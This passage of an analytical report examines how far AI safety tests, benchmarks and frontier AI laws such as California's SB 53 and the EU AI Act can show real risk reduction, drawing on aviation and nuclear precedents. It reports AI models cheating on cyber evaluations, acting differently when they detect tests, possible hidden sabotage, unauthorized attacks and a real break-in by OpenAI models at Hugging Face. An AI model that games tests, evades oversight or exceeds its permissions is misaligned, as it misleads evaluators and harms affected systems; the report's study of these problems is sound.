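A developer can copy an AI model exactly and run it thousands of times in a simulation, which nobody can do with a reactor or a bank. How much this helps depends on what the simulation can reveal.

### What a test can show

AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (December 2026) reports a test of the two OpenAI models on a simulated company network with strong defenses and no deliberately planted way in. Both models broke in without human help in every completed run, which shows that they can break into a network of this kind. The test had no active defenders, a setup error gave the models extra access at the start, and AISI ran them with the misuse safeguards off. The result therefore can't show how the models would do against an alert security team, or what members of the public could do with them.

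The pace was also striking. In April, Claude Mythos Preview became the first model to complete an earlier, weakly defended test network, succeeding in 3 of 10 attempts, AISI reported. Constantin (2026) writes in *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* that AISI spent five months building Zero Energy, and that its chief executive had expected the test to hold for much longer.

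A failed test is much weaker evidence. Part of the problem is luck, as with a short record without accidents, and running the test more often solves this. But more runs don't help if every run limits the agent in the same way. For example, evaluators usually cap how much computing power an agent can use, and AISI found that raising the cap changes how capable the agent appears.

GPT-5.6 Sol, an older OpenAI model, failed every attempt at Zero Energy, yet it was one of the two models involved in the real break-in at Hugging Face. The other, an internal research model, was the main driver, and Hugging Face's network was surely different from Zero Energy's. Still, anyone who had concluded from the failed attempts that GPT-5.6 Sol couldn't take part in a serious break-in would have been wrong.

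A pass can also mislead if the model finds a shortcut. AISI found cheating in all of its cybersecurity evaluations. Evaluators can usually catch it by reading the record of a successful run, but they can't tell from the record of a failed run what the model could have done with better tools or more time.

Hidden tendencies are even harder to rule out than abilities, because they may appear only in rare circumstances. If a model sabotaged 1 task in 1,000, a test of 122 runs would have an 89% chance of finding nothing, but a million real tasks would include about 1,000 cases of sabotage. Models can also sometimes tell a test from real use, and may behave differently when they do.

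Bengio and colleagues call the difference between test results and real-world behavior the "evaluation gap". They point to tests that don't measure the skill they are meant to measure, and to failures that nobody thought to test for. They also cite a study of models that developers had adjusted to sound warmer. These models became 10 to 30 percentage points more likely to make errors, such as giving unsafe medical advice, while their scores on standard tests stayed about the same. Tests also tend to overstate how useful a model will be in practice. Bengio and colleagues say that finding no risks through red-teaming does not mean the risks are low.

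Developers sometimes act on this principle. Before releasing Astra, OpenAI announced that it "cannot rule out" that the model had reached Critical, the top level of cyber risk in its safety framework, so it tested its safeguards more. This is a sensible response to an uncertain test. But the model's strong scores prompted the doubt, so the same rule would not help with a dangerous model that scored badly.

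### Do safety scores measure safety?

Researchers also publish benchmarks, standard sets of test questions or tasks, that are meant to measure safety. *Safetywashing* (2024) compared dozens of models' scores on these benchmarks with their general ability. Scores on many of the benchmarks correlated highly with both general ability and the amount of computing used in training. For instance, a model that knows more facts will probably do better on a test of truthfulness, even if nobody has worked on making it honest. A company could then present an ordinary improvement in ability as progress on safety, which is the practice the title refers to.

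Such an improvement is still useful despite the correlation, because people are better off with a model that makes fewer mistakes. But the correlation undermines the use of the score as a proxy for safety work, since the score would have risen without any. The improvement also does little to address the fear that a very capable model will be dangerous because it is capable. The study proposed defining safety research by goals that researchers can separate from general ability in their data.

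Later results suggest that some measures of safety do not always improve as models become more capable. In September 2026 AISI reported that in simulations GPT-6 Astra attempted unauthorized attacks through other people's software more often than earlier, less capable OpenAI models had. Stanford HAI reports that several leading models were rated "Good" or "Very Good" on a safety benchmark under normal use, but that every model tested did worse when people deliberately tried to get around its safeguards. It also cites studies in which training for greater safety reduced accuracy.

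None of this repeats the 2024 analysis on current models, so it is unclear what share of today's benchmarks mostly track ability. There is also little to compare, because almost all leading developers publish results on ability but few publish results on safety and other responsible-AI benchmarks.

### Do present harms teach enough?

Some researchers expect people to learn to manage AI as they learned to manage earlier technologies. Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, argued in *AI as Normal Technology* (2025) that AI will spread through the economy over decades, which gives institutions time to adapt. On this view, companies and regulators learn from fraud, break-ins and near misses, and fix what goes wrong.

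The evidence supports this view for common harms, where people can compare results with and without a safeguard, and to some extent for near misses. AISI changed its testing within weeks, and the software maintainer who refused the malicious code was following ordinary good practice. But feedback helps only if someone acts on it in time, and OpenAI had weeks of warning signs before the break-in at Hugging Face. Rapid improvement in models is also a problem for this view, because a lesson from one model may be out of date by the next.

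Small harms may also be poor evidence about large ones. Better fraud figures won't show whether a model could help someone make a pathogen, just as a bank's daily losses revealed little about a crisis. Narayanan and Kapoor's case is therefore strongest if catastrophes grow out of smaller failures of the same kind. The incidents of 2026 suggest that some would, since agents visibly went beyond their instructions without causing a disaster. Nobody can say whether a more capable model would also fail visibly before causing one.

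Collman, Rogero and Brewer reject this comparison with earlier technologies in *Existing Safety Frameworks Imply Unreasonable Confidence* (2025), part of a series from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit known for warning that superintelligent AI could cause human extinction. They accept that society could tolerate more than fifty years of learning from car crashes before the three-point seat belt, because even a terrible crash kills a limited number of people, but they see no such limit with frontier AI.

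They mainly criticize the safety frameworks that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI published between December 2023 and March 2025. They argue that a test gives a lower bound on what a model can do, but the frameworks treat it as an upper bound. None of the five adequately allowed for tests that miss a dangerous ability or described a process for estimating the probability of disaster. They also found a contradiction in Anthropic's framework. The company left highly persuasive models out of its commitments because it did not understand the risk well enough, yet it promised to make a compelling case that no threat it left untested was substantial.

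As with bank stress tests, a reassuring result is weak evidence if the test often misses the problem. Suppose evaluators think there is an even chance that a new model has a dangerous ability, and a test then finds no sign of it. If the test detects the ability 95% of the time, the chance that the model has it falls to about 5%. If the test detects it only 60% of the time, the chance is still 29%. A company that publishes the result without the detection rate leaves out the number readers most need to interpret it.

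The cybersecurity results support Collman and colleagues on this point, since limited computing power or a different setup can hide what a model can do. Their criticism is less fair to companies that respond to doubt with extra safeguards, as OpenAI did with Astra. Collman and colleagues believe that an extinction-scale disaster is very likely, but the flaws they find in the frameworks show only that companies haven't justified their confidence in safety, which isn't evidence of danger. They acknowledge that readers can accept the criticism without sharing that belief.

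As a remedy, Collman and colleagues propose that companies publish numerical estimates of the total risk, including risks nobody has thought of. Any such number would be largely a guess, and publishing it could become a ritual of its own. For example, in the nuclear industry, which they hold up as a model, the NRC's precise risk figure for Davis-Besse left out corrosion. They reply that even a guess is useful because other people can criticize it. The Davis-Besse case also supports this reply, since GAO's consultants could spot the omission only because the NRC had written down its calculation.

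## What do AI safety rules ask companies to show, and does it reduce risk?

California, New York and the European Union now have laws that require frontier AI developers to document how they manage catastrophic risks. Officials can check compliance with most of these requirements by reading documents, without learning whether any model has become less dangerous. Japan's inspectors similarly checked whether TEPCO followed its safety rules.

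### What the laws require

Governor Gavin Newsom signed California's SB 53 in September 2025, and it took effect on January 1, 2026, according to Goodwin's *California Moves to Regulate Frontier AI With a Focus on Catastrophic Risk* (2025). It covers models trained with more than 10^26 computing operations, and its main duties apply to developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue. The law's text, in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), defines a catastrophe as a single incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or does more than $1 billion of damage, through a weapon of mass destruction, an unsupervised cyberattack or crime, or a model that escapes control.

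New York's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* imposes nearly the same duties starting January 1, 2027. The EU's AI Act has applied to general-purpose models since August 2025, with heavier duties for those that pose "systemic risk". Companies can show they meet these duties by signing the Code of Practice, a voluntary document that spells them out.

| Duty | California | New York | EU Act and Code | Kind of duty |
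|---|---|---|---|---|
| Safety framework | Publish it, follow it, review it yearly | The same | Write it, follow it, send it to the regulator | Procedure |
| New model | Publish a summary of the risk tests | The same | Send a report to the regulator | Procedure |
| Serious incident | Report within 15 days, or 24 hours if lives are in danger | Report within 72 hours, or 24 if lives are in danger | Report by a deadline that depends on severity | Procedure |
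| Public statements | Say nothing materially false about catastrophic risk | The same | Give the regulator no misleading information | Keeps the procedures honest |
| Level of risk | None | None | Assess and reduce systemic risk | Closest to an outcome |

New York nearly had an outcome duty too. According to Mondaq's *New York Enacts Responsible AI Safety and Education Act*, the original act barred large developers from releasing a model if this would create "an unreasonable risk of critical harm". The legislature has since replaced that text and dropped the ban. Mondaq had noted that nobody had defined an unreasonable risk, which left the question to later rules or lawsuits. A court can easily confirm that a company published a document, but to decide how much risk is too much, it needs an estimate that nobody can yet make well. The ban might still have worked, because judges apply vague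 standards elsewhere, such as whether an employer took reasonable care to prevent harassment.

Even the EU's duty depends heavily on the companies, because the Code of Practice asks signatories to go ahead with a model only if its systemic risks are acceptable by criteria they set and apply themselves. The Code also asks them to assign four responsibilities (overseeing risk, owning it, supporting and monitoring its management, and providing assurance) and to promote a healthy risk culture, according to the European Commission's *Risk responsibility allocation in the EU GPAI Code of Practice* (2026). It is harder for a regulator to check a company's culture than to confirm from a chart that someone holds each role.

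*Toward a Federal Framework*, a comparison of nine laws, bills and voluntary codes by the Washington think tank CSIS, found that the strictest American bills failed while milder ones that mirrored industry practice became law. California lawmakers noted in SB 53 that the major developers already published frameworks voluntarily. Edelman described something similar in employment law, where judges came to treat whatever employers had already built as compliance. Still, AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) argues with good reason that mandated transparency is the right place to start, because the technology changes faster than detailed rules can follow.

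### Who checks

*Trust but Verify* (Ziosi et al., 2026), a Carnegie Endowment report, describes SB 53 as a bargain in which the state trusts companies to design their own safety practices and disclose the evidence, and public bodies verify the companies' claims. But *Why SB 53 Would be Inadequate as a Federal Standard* (2025), a paper by the advocacy group ARI, argues that the law provides no systematic way to check compliance, so enforcement will depend on journalists, whistleblowers and the attorney general's suspicions.

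The text of SB 53 mostly supports the critics. California's Office of Emergency Services must review the incident reports that developers send, but the law gives it no power to test a model or enter a company. The law does protect whistleblowers, and it requires large developers to give staff an anonymous way to raise concerns. Ziosi and colleagues also want the state to strengthen its ability to carry out evaluations.

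The EU has stronger enforcement powers than California or New York. Since August 2, 2026, the European Commission has been able to evaluate models, restrict their sale and fine companies up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million (Stan 2026, *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*). For a developer with $20 billion in revenue, 3% is $600 million. California's maximum fine is $1 million per violation, which is 0.005% of that revenue. New York's is $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for each later one.

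All three systems are young. The EU's AI Office, the part of the Commission that enforces these rules, sent its first formal requests for information on August 24 (Mätzler, *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*). Critics had complained about the pace and funding of enforcement (Uuk, *The EU AI Act Newsletter #112*, 2026), and by late November the Commission was questioning OpenAI and Anthropic about safety incidents (Uuk, *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*, 2026). New York's oversight office made its first full-time hire in September (Spangler, *NYS' new AI oversight office gets first full-time hire, Gov. Hochul announces*, 2026). The state's attorney general announced an AI enforcement unit in November, and developers must register by January 1 (EconoTimes, *New York Attorney General Creates AI Unit to Enforce RAISE Act*, 2026).

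### A break-in that the law did not cover

SB 53 had been in force for half a year when OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face's systems in July 2026, but it did not cover the event, Pho (2026) reports in *California's first AI safety law didn't cover the first rogue AI hacks*. The law's definition of a "critical safety incident" generally requires a death, an injury or a catastrophe. The only near miss it includes is a model deceiving its developer to get around the developer's controls, outside a test designed to provoke this, in a way that makes a catastrophe materially more likely.

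*欧盟AI监管进入“实质执法”阶段* (高, 2026) reports that Brando Benifei, a member of the European Parliament who helped write the AI Act, complained that the EU had learned of the break-in from a company blog post.

Lawmakers wanted the state to learn early about emerging dangers, but a developer could report everything the law asked for without serving that purpose, which is a means–ends gap. Suppose AI agents break out of their test environments 50 times a year, and one escape in 1,000 kills someone. If developers had to report only deaths, the state would get one report every 20 years on average. If they had to report every escape, it would get 50 a year.

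A broader definition could overwhelm a small office with trivial reports, and companies might look less hard for events they would have to disclose. But the gap was bad enough that OpenAI, which had opposed SB 53, asked California to strengthen it (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack*). OpenAI may also have wanted to look responsible after an embarrassing month.

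### Could an outsider verify the claims?

A model that hides its goals whenever it notices a test can leave the same record as a model with no hidden goals. Seth and Sankarapu (2026) therefore argue in *Behavioural Assurance Cannot Verify the Safety Claims Governance Now Demands* that watching a model's behavior cannot establish the absence of deception, though they accept that it is often enough to show that the model has an ability or to measure its bias.

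Seth and Sankarapu compared 21 governance instruments, from binding laws to voluntary company frameworks. For each, they judged how much access to a model a verifier would need to check the safety claims, and how much access outside testers routinely got. The scale has five levels. At the lowest, testers can only observe the model's behavior. At the next three, they can read internal documents, then examine parts of the model's workings, then examine all of them. At the highest, they work inside the state. Seth and Sankarapu coded an instrument green if testers had enough access, amber if special arrangements could close the gap, and red if closing it would take access that verifiers do not have at scale.

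| Instrument | Code |
|---|---|
| California's SB 53 | Red |
| EU AI Act, duties for systemic-risk models | Amber |
| South Korea's AI Basic Act | Amber |
| India's AI Governance Guidelines | Amber |
| Council of Europe's AI convention | Amber |
| OECD's 2019 AI recommendation | Amber |
| Singapore's testing framework | Green and amber |

The color codes involve a lot of judgment. In the paper's table, SB 53, the EU duties and the South Korean law all accept behavior and documents as evidence, yet only SB 53 is red. The difference must come from how Seth and Sankarapu read the claims behind each law. SB 53 requires a developer to describe how it assesses risk, not to prove that a model has no hidden goals. A red code therefore means that outsiders could not check the strongest claims a company might make, but a company can comply with SB 53 without making those claims.

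Two other details weaken the comparison. Seth and Sankarapu measured access using the voluntary agreements of 2024 and 2025, before the EU gained its power to evaluate models. They also say California dropped civil penalties when it replaced an earlier, vetoed bill with SB 53, but SB 53 includes them. They report that their overall result holds under plausible recoding of the disputed cases.

Seth and Sankarapu's remedy is to give testers access to a model's internals. They cite a study in which simple classifiers reading a model's internal activity caught 95–99% of deceptive answers while wrongly flagging 1% of honest ones. Even at that accuracy, rare deception would be hard to identify. If 100 of 100,000 answers were deceptive, such a classifier would flag 95 to 99 of them, along with about 1,000 honest ones. They concede that the science of reading models' internals is not mature enough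 to close the gap alone.

Their argument shows that nobody can rule out means–ends decoupling in these laws, where companies comply without reducing risk. The companies' safeguards may still work, even though outsiders cannot verify that they do.

### Commitments that change quietly

SB 53 allows penalties for companies that break their own frameworks, so what they promise matters. In December 2025, SaferAI, a French nonprofit, published scores for the frameworks of twelve developers, based on 65 criteria taken from risk management in established industries. The scores ranged from 8% to 35%. SaferAI estimated that a company would reach 52% if it adopted every good practice found in its competitors' frameworks. The scores rate only the documents, so a careless company could score well by copying good wording, and a careful company with a vague framework would score badly.

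Companies also revise their promises. In *Silent Revision*, Zhu (2026) collected every public version of the twelve developers' frameworks that he could retrieve and traced 710 commitments through twelve revisions. He counted a change as material if it altered, for example, who must act, what triggers the duty or how binding the duty is. He then checked whether someone who read only the company's account of the revision would learn of the change.

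| Measure | Result |
|---|---|
| Material changes the company's account did not clearly identify | 64% |
| Material changes the account did not mention even in general terms | 30% |
| Changes that weakened or removed a commitment | 75% |
| Weakened commitments not clearly identified | 70% |
| Strengthened commitments not clearly identified | 52% |

Zhu considers two explanations for the unannounced changes. In a large organization, the person who writes the summary may not know about every change, so the summary would omit improvements and retreats alike. Or the company may prefer not to advertise retreats, as Meyer and Rowan's theory would predict. Both explanations seem partly right. More than half of the improvements also went unannounced, though companies have no motive to hide them, and retreats went unannounced even more often.

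The study's main weakness is its coding. An AI system from the Claude family made the first pass, and Zhu, who designed the rules and had a hypothesis to defend, settled the difficult cases himself. No second person coded the changes independently. Repeated runs of the AI produced very similar codes, but this shows only that it was consistent. Most of Zhu's corrections moved items from "silent" to "partly announced", which lowers the 30% figure.

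Some companies do better. Anthropic has published a full marked-up comparison with each revision of its main safety policy since version 2.2. Zhu traced one of these comparisons and found five material changes among 61 commitments, all five marked. But Anthropic has withdrawn three earlier versions of a separate compliance document from the portal that hosts it, so readers can see that document's list of changes but cannot check it against the old texts. Records of changes will matter more now that SB 53 requires a justification within 30 days of any material change. A company that replaced "we will test every model" with "we will test models where appropriate" could justify the new policy in general terms without quoting the old one.

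Some companies have retreated from their most important safety promises. In July 2026, seven outside reviewers graded nine companies for the Future of Life Institute's AI Safety Index and found that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had weakened or dropped earlier commitments to pause development if their models approached specified danger thresholds, according to Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow*. No company scored above a C+. The grades are opinions, and the institute and several of its reviewers have long warned about advanced AI. Mistral, which received a failing grade, objected that the method penalizes companies that publish their models for others to adapt and examine. The finding about pauses is more reliable than the grades because anyone can compare the companies' earlier and current commitments, and it is consistent with Zhu's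 count.

Weakening a promise doesn't fit either kind of decoupling, because the company's practice may fully match its new policy. Under SB 53, it is also the easiest way to avoid a violation. A developer that expects to miss a commitment can delete it, publish the new framework with a reason, and comply in full. The World Bank's borrowers did much the same when they chose targets they were sure to meet.

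### Did OpenAI break its own framework?

The best-known allegation of a gap between policy and practice came in February 2026. The Midas Project, a nonprofit that tracks AI companies' promises, accused OpenAI of violating SB 53 when it released GPT-5.3-Codex, a programming model. It was the first model OpenAI had rated "High" for cybersecurity risk. The Midas Project argued that, under OpenAI's framework, this rating required safeguards to keep the model from acting against the company's intentions, for example by deceiving it or sabotaging its work, and that OpenAI had released the model without them.

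OpenAI replied that its framework was ambiguously worded. It said it had intended the safeguards for models that combine strong hacking ability with the ability to work independently for long periods, and that its tests did not show that this model could work independently for that long. It said it was confident that it had complied with the law.

Whether OpenAI broke its framework depends on the meaning of an unclear sentence, and OpenAI, which wrote the sentence, prefers the milder reading. SB 53 excuses false statements that a company makes reasonably and in good faith, but it has no such exception for breaking a framework. Only the attorney general can sue. If courts accepted every developer's reading of its own ambiguous wording, vague frameworks would be safer for companies than precise ones. The case is weak evidence of decoupling because OpenAI published the rating and its reasoning,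 which allowed The Midas Project to object.

### An audit law with compliance data

New York City has enforced a narrower law, Local Law 144, since July 2023. An employer that uses software to screen applicants must get an independent bias audit every year, publish a summary and notify candidates. In *Null Compliance* (2024), Wright, Muenster and colleagues had 155 students search the websites of 391 employers. The students found 18 audit reports and 13 notices.

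The 95% of employers without a report did not necessarily break the law. It covers only software that substantially assists or replaces human judgment, and employers decide for themselves whether theirs does. An employer without a report may use no such software, may have decided that its software doesn't count, or may be ignoring the law. The title refers to outsiders' inability to tell which. In December 2025 the state comptroller reported that the city had reviewed 32 companies and found one case of noncompliance, while state auditors found at least 17 possible cases among the same companies. This difference is evidence of policy–practice decoupling in AI regulation.

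Employers who do comply may still do little to reduce discrimination. The audit compares how often the software selects people from different groups. If it picks 50% of men and 30% of women, the ratio is 0.6, and the employer must publish it. The audit law doesn't require the employer to improve the ratio, although ordinary discrimination law still applies.

Frontier developers have less room to decide that a law doesn't apply to them. SB 53 uses revenue and computing power as thresholds, and officials and journalists have only a few such companies to watch. But developers know best how much computing power they used, and a capable model trained with less computing power than the threshold falls outside the law. California's Department of Technology must recommend by January 1, 2027 whether to change the definitions, and SB 53 directs it to favor ones that outsiders can verify.

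### What staff report, and what documents prove

*What We Know about Responsible AI Practices in Industry* (Deng, Balayn and colleagues, 2026) reviews 161 studies of people who build AI products, covering daily work that laws and published frameworks don't show. It found that awareness of responsible AI had grown, work on it had become more professional and routine, and companies had adopted more toolkits and guidelines. But staff still lacked training and support from their organizations, and the tools often didn't fit their products.

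Companies seem to carry out these policies with too few resources rather than ignore them. It is mostly unknown whether the work makes products safer, because only two of the 161 studies ran controlled experiments and most relied on interviews. People who agree to an interview about responsible AI probably care about it more than their colleagues do. The review covers fairness, privacy and similar concerns more than catastrophes, and its searches ended before SB 53 took effect. Five of its nine authors work at Microsoft.

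Companies can now use generative AI to produce a long risk assessment without anyone thinking about the risk. Gur-Arieh and Fazelpour (2026), in *Generative AI & Two Forms of Decoupling*, distinguish three reasons to value the work behind a text. The work can be evidence of something hidden, as an essay is evidence of what a student knows. It can make the writer think, as a judge may deliberate more carefully when she has to give reasons. It can also be part of what the text is. For example, buyers who paid $599 for Bob Dylan books that were supposed to be hand-signed felt cheated when they learned that a machine had signed them, although the signatures looked perfect.

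Their examples come from schools, courts and public life, but the same three reasons apply to a safety framework. A regulator who reads a detailed assessment may infer that engineers studied the hazards. The engineers may discover a hazard because they had to describe it. And an executive's signature makes a named person answerable. If an AI system drafts the assessment, the regulator loses her evidence that engineers studied the hazards, and the engineers lose the chance to discover hazards by describing them. The signature may still make the executive answerable. Even if the engineers wrote every word, the regulator loses some evidence because she can no longer tell whether they did.

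Gur-Arieh and Fazelpour warn that a repair can restore one function but not another. An oral exam shows what a student understands but doesn't give her practice in building a written argument. Likewise, a regulator could question engineers to learn whether they understand the risks, but the engineers would still miss hazards they would have noticed only while writing. The argument is conceptual, and nobody has measured how much of a typical framework or model report comes from AI. A good AI draft could also include hazards the engineers had missed.

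### When tests changed decisions

Safety tests are not pure ritual, because several results have led companies to delay a release or add protections. In 2019 OpenAI held back the full version of its language model GPT-2 for nine months out of concern about misuse. In May 2025 Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 with stricter protections, including filters against help with biological weapons and tighter security for the model, because it could no longer rule out that the model had reached a danger threshold in its framework. OpenAI made a similar decision about GPT-6 Astra's hacking ability.

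According to CSIS, Anthropic restricted access in April 2026 to Mythos, a model that had found thousands of software vulnerabilities on its own. The decision is good evidence that test results influence what the company sells. It is weaker evidence that frameworks do, since CSIS describes Mythos as crossing a threshold that existing voluntary frameworks were not designed to anticipate. A company that cares about safety may also hold a model back whether or not a framework requires it.

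In November 2026 Axios reported that many employees at Anthropic and OpenAI no longer believed their companies could safely release their strongest internal models, which were far more powerful than their public ones. Some staff thought the problems could be fixed, while others wanted training to stop. These are employees' views, and a company may also hold a model back because it is expensive to run or unfinished. But a company that sells access to models gives up revenue by keeping its best one private, so a delay is stronger evidence of concern than a published promise.

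Withholding a model also leaves some of the risk in place. An internal research model was the main driver of the Hugging Face break-in, and Anthropic told Axios that keeping a model internal does not make it safe. SB 53 therefore requires large developers to send the state a summary of their assessments of risk from internal use, normally every three months. The law exempts these summaries from public disclosure.

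None of these cases shows either kind of decoupling. The companies ran a procedure, got a worrying result and took expensive precautions. But the cases are a biased sample, since companies have much more reason to announce precautions than worrying results they ignored. And a decision to add safeguards doesn't show that they work. After releasing GPT-2 in full, OpenAI said it had seen no strong evidence of misuse, which could mean that its precautions worked or that they were unnecessary.

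### Could more rules mean less control?

Frimpong (2026) goes further than critics who think safety rules achieve little, proposing in *The Governance Inversion Hypothesis* that growing regulation can leave organizations with less control over their AI systems than before. He suggests four ways this could happen. Companies divide authority among legal, compliance, ethics and technical departments until nobody clearly owns a decision. They set up visible bodies, such as advisory committees without a veto. They depend on outside suppliers whose systems they can't inspect, while remaining accountable for the results. Overlapping approvals slow any attempt to step in.

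Frimpong says he has not tested this hypothesis and does not expect it to hold everywhere. Parts of it fit frontier developers poorly, because his main examples are banks, hospitals and insurers that buy AI from others, whereas Anthropic and OpenAI build their own models and can switch them off. Some rules also work against the effect he describes. The EU Code's four responsibilities are supposed to make it clear who answers for a risk, although the four responsible parties could also each wait for the others to act.

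A researcher could test the hypothesis by measuring how long companies take to pause a model after an employee raises an alarm, and whether that time grows as they add committees. Companies hold those records. The hypothesis would fail if companies with more formal oversight paused their models at least as quickly as those with less.

### Have the rules reduced risk?

Some of the safeguards have probably reduced risk. A filter that blocks instructions for making a pathogen must stop at least some people from getting them, though we don't know how many of those people could have caused a disaster. It is much harder to credit the laws with reducing risk, because the companies wrote frameworks, tested models and held back GPT-2 before any of these laws existed. SB 53 has been in force for eleven months, the EU has been able to fine developers for four months, and New York's law has not yet taken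 effect.

The clearest possible effect of these rules is on the commitments companies make. Before 2026, a company that quietly broke its own safety framework risked only its reputation. In California it now also risks a lawsuit. This could lead companies to keep commitments they would otherwise have ignored, or to make fewer commitments. Zhu's method could help tell these effects apart if someone compared how often developers weakened their frameworks before and after January 2026, and checked which of the remaining commitments they kept. The comparison needs only public documents, but checking whether commitments were kept would require information from inside the companies.

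## What keeps procedures useful when results stay hidden?

People in aviation, nuclear power and the military have needed inside information about safety for decades and have found several ways to get and use it. Each of these methods has also become mere paperwork somewhere.

### Reports from people who made the mistake

On December 1, 1974, a TWA airliner descending toward Dulles airport near Washington hit a mountain, and all 92 people on board died. The crew had misunderstood when they could safely descend. Six weeks earlier a United Airlines crew had made the same mistake and narrowly missed the mountain. United warned its own pilots, but the warning never reached TWA.

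In 1975 the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) invited pilots to report unsafe events. Many didn't want to confess to the agency that could suspend their licenses, so in 1976 NASA, which has no power to punish pilots, began collecting the reports instead. NASA removes identifying details before it shares a report. If the FAA later discovers an unintentional violation, it normally waives the fine or suspension for a pilot who reported it within ten days. The protection doesn't cover accidents, crimes, deliberate violations, or pilots with another violation in the past five years.

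By the late 2010s NASA was receiving about 100,000 reports a year. Fatal airline accidents had become much rarer by then, but cockpit warning systems and pilot training had also improved, so nobody can say how much the reports contributed. Their value is easier to see in small cases. If several pilots report the same confusing chart, someone can correct it and check whether the reports stop.

A reporting system becomes a ritual when records pile up and nobody acts on them. In January 2025, an Army helicopter and an airliner collided near Reagan National Airport in Washington, killing 67 people. The National Transportation Safety Board then reviewed existing flight data and found that airliners and helicopters near the airport had come within one nautical mile horizontally and 400 feet vertically of each other more than 15,000 times between October 2021 and December 2024. In 85 of these cases,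 they were less than 1,500 feet apart horizontally and less than 200 feet apart vertically. The FAA had the data but had not moved the helicopter route.

### Inspection by companies that share the losses

After the partial meltdown at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania in 1979, American nuclear companies founded the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO) to inspect one another's plants. *Hostages of Each Other* (1994), by the political scientist Joseph Rees, explains that they did this because the public and the regulator would hold the whole industry responsible for the next accident, so every company's future depended on its worst member. Under federal law, if an accident at any plant costs more than that plant's insurance covers, every reactor owner must also contribute, up to well over $100 million per reactor.

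Suppose a plant saves $1 million a year by skimping on maintenance, which adds 1 in 10,000 to its yearly risk of a meltdown. If a meltdown would cost the owner $5 billion, the expected cost is $500,000 a year, so skimping pays. But if a meltdown would also cost 50 other companies $1 billion each, their combined expected cost is $5 million a year. Those companies have a strong reason to stop the skimping, and their engineers know how to recognize it.

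INPO's teams, which include staff from other plants, visit each plant about every two years. INPO grades each plant privately, and chief executives learn at a yearly meeting how their plants compare. The industry's insurer also considers the grades when it sets premiums.

Rees's best example is the Peach Bottom plant in Pennsylvania, which the NRC shut down in 1987 after finding that control room operators had slept on duty. INPO had criticized the plant's management for years without much effect. In early 1988 INPO's president wrote a scathing letter to the company's leadership, and the company's chairman and president both soon left. But the letter came after the NRC had closed the plant, and Rees concludes that peer pressure depended on the threat of regulatory action. The chemical industry's Responsible Care program initially relied on peer pressure without such a threat, with poor results.

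Unplanned reactor shutdowns at a typical American plant fell from several a year in 1980 to fewer than one a year by the end of the 1990s. The decline wasn't due to INPO alone, because the NRC had also tightened its rules and companies earn more when their reactors keep running.

Peer inspection can become a ritual if peers go easy on one another, and INPO keeps its reports confidential, so outsiders would find this hard to detect. Peers may also share a blind spot. INPO visits plants every two years, so its inspectors must have been at Davis-Besse while the reactor head was corroding.

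### Written arguments instead of checklists

A checklist records whether a reactor's backup pump started during its weekly test. A safety case is a written argument, backed by evidence, that a particular system is safe enough for a particular use. It might state that the reactor will stay cool if the main pump stops, because the backup starts reliably in tests and will start as reliably in an emergency. Writing down that last assumption lets an engineer challenge it, for example by asking whether the pump would start in an earthquake.

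Britain required safety cases for offshore oil platforms after an explosion on Piper Alpha killed 167 people in 1988. A government inspector had visited weeks earlier and found little wrong, and the judge who led the inquiry called such inspections superficial. Large leaks of oil and gas on British platforms became less common in the following decades, though equipment and other rules changed too. In 2011 the MIT engineer Nancy Leveson argued that there was little evidence that safety cases work, and that people who set out to argue that a system is safe tend to look for evidence that it is.

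In September 2006 a Nimrod, a British military patrol aircraft, caught fire over Afghanistan minutes after refueling in midair, and all 14 people on board died. Leaking fuel had probably touched a hot pipe. The manufacturer, BAE Systems, and the Ministry of Defence had finished the aircraft's safety case the year before. In *The Nimrod Review* (2009), the lawyer Charles Haddon-Cave found that BAE had left more than 40% of the hazards "open" and more than 30% "unclassified". The people involved treated the safety case as paperwork because they assumed that the Nimrod, which had flown for about thirty years, was "safe anyway".

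Haddon-Cave also concluded that a careful safety case would have found the fire risk and prevented the accident. He therefore wanted to keep the method but make the documents shorter, have the people who operate the equipment write them, and call them "risk cases", so that writers would look for danger rather than argue for safety.

### Watching what a policy does

A company can also look for the effects of its own policies. *How Companies Restrain Means–Ends Decoupling* (Athanasopoulou, Marti and colleagues, 2024) compares four multinational companies, using 81 interviews with managers and 70 documents. It assesses 13 social and environmental initiatives by whether managers and intended beneficiaries thought the initiatives had achieved their goals.

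| Company (pseudonym) | Initiatives that achieved their goal | Interviewees who stressed the role of lower-level managers |
|---|---|---|
| SouthMining | 3 of 4 | 8 of 22 |
| WaterCo | 2 of 3 | 5 of 22 |
| NorthMining | 1 of 3 | 0 of 18 |
| TobaCo | 0 of 3 | 1 of 18 |

At SouthMining and WaterCo, local managers learned how a policy was affecting their area and adjusted it. NorthMining and TobaCo collected information centrally and made practices uniform. NorthMining paid taxes to local authorities that were supposed to benefit people near one of its mines, but corrupt officials diverted most of the money. Residents occupied the mine, the government sent troops, and many people died. The company's head of legal affairs said, "we obeyed all the laws, we paid all the taxes".

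The evidence is suggestive at best. The researchers started with companies that had done well or badly and looked for differences between them, and their interviews did not focus on how companies gather knowledge. A water company may also have an easier task than a tobacco company trying to end child labor.

The most relevant initiative for safeguards is one that failed, SouthMining's whistle-blowing program to make its mines safer. Its managers considered the program a success, but the evidence from workers was negative. The same disagreement appeared in two of TobaCo's initiatives. A company that asks only its managers about a policy's effects may therefore hear mostly good news. When accidents are rare, even the people a safeguard protects can't tell whether it worked.

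Outsiders can check whether a company applies a policy consistently, but it is much harder for them to tell whether it learns. Athanasopoulou and colleagues suggest asking who may change a practice and what the company learned from its failures. If ratings depended on the answers, companies would probably rehearse them, and a yearly "lessons learned" meeting could become another ritual.

### People who care about the goal

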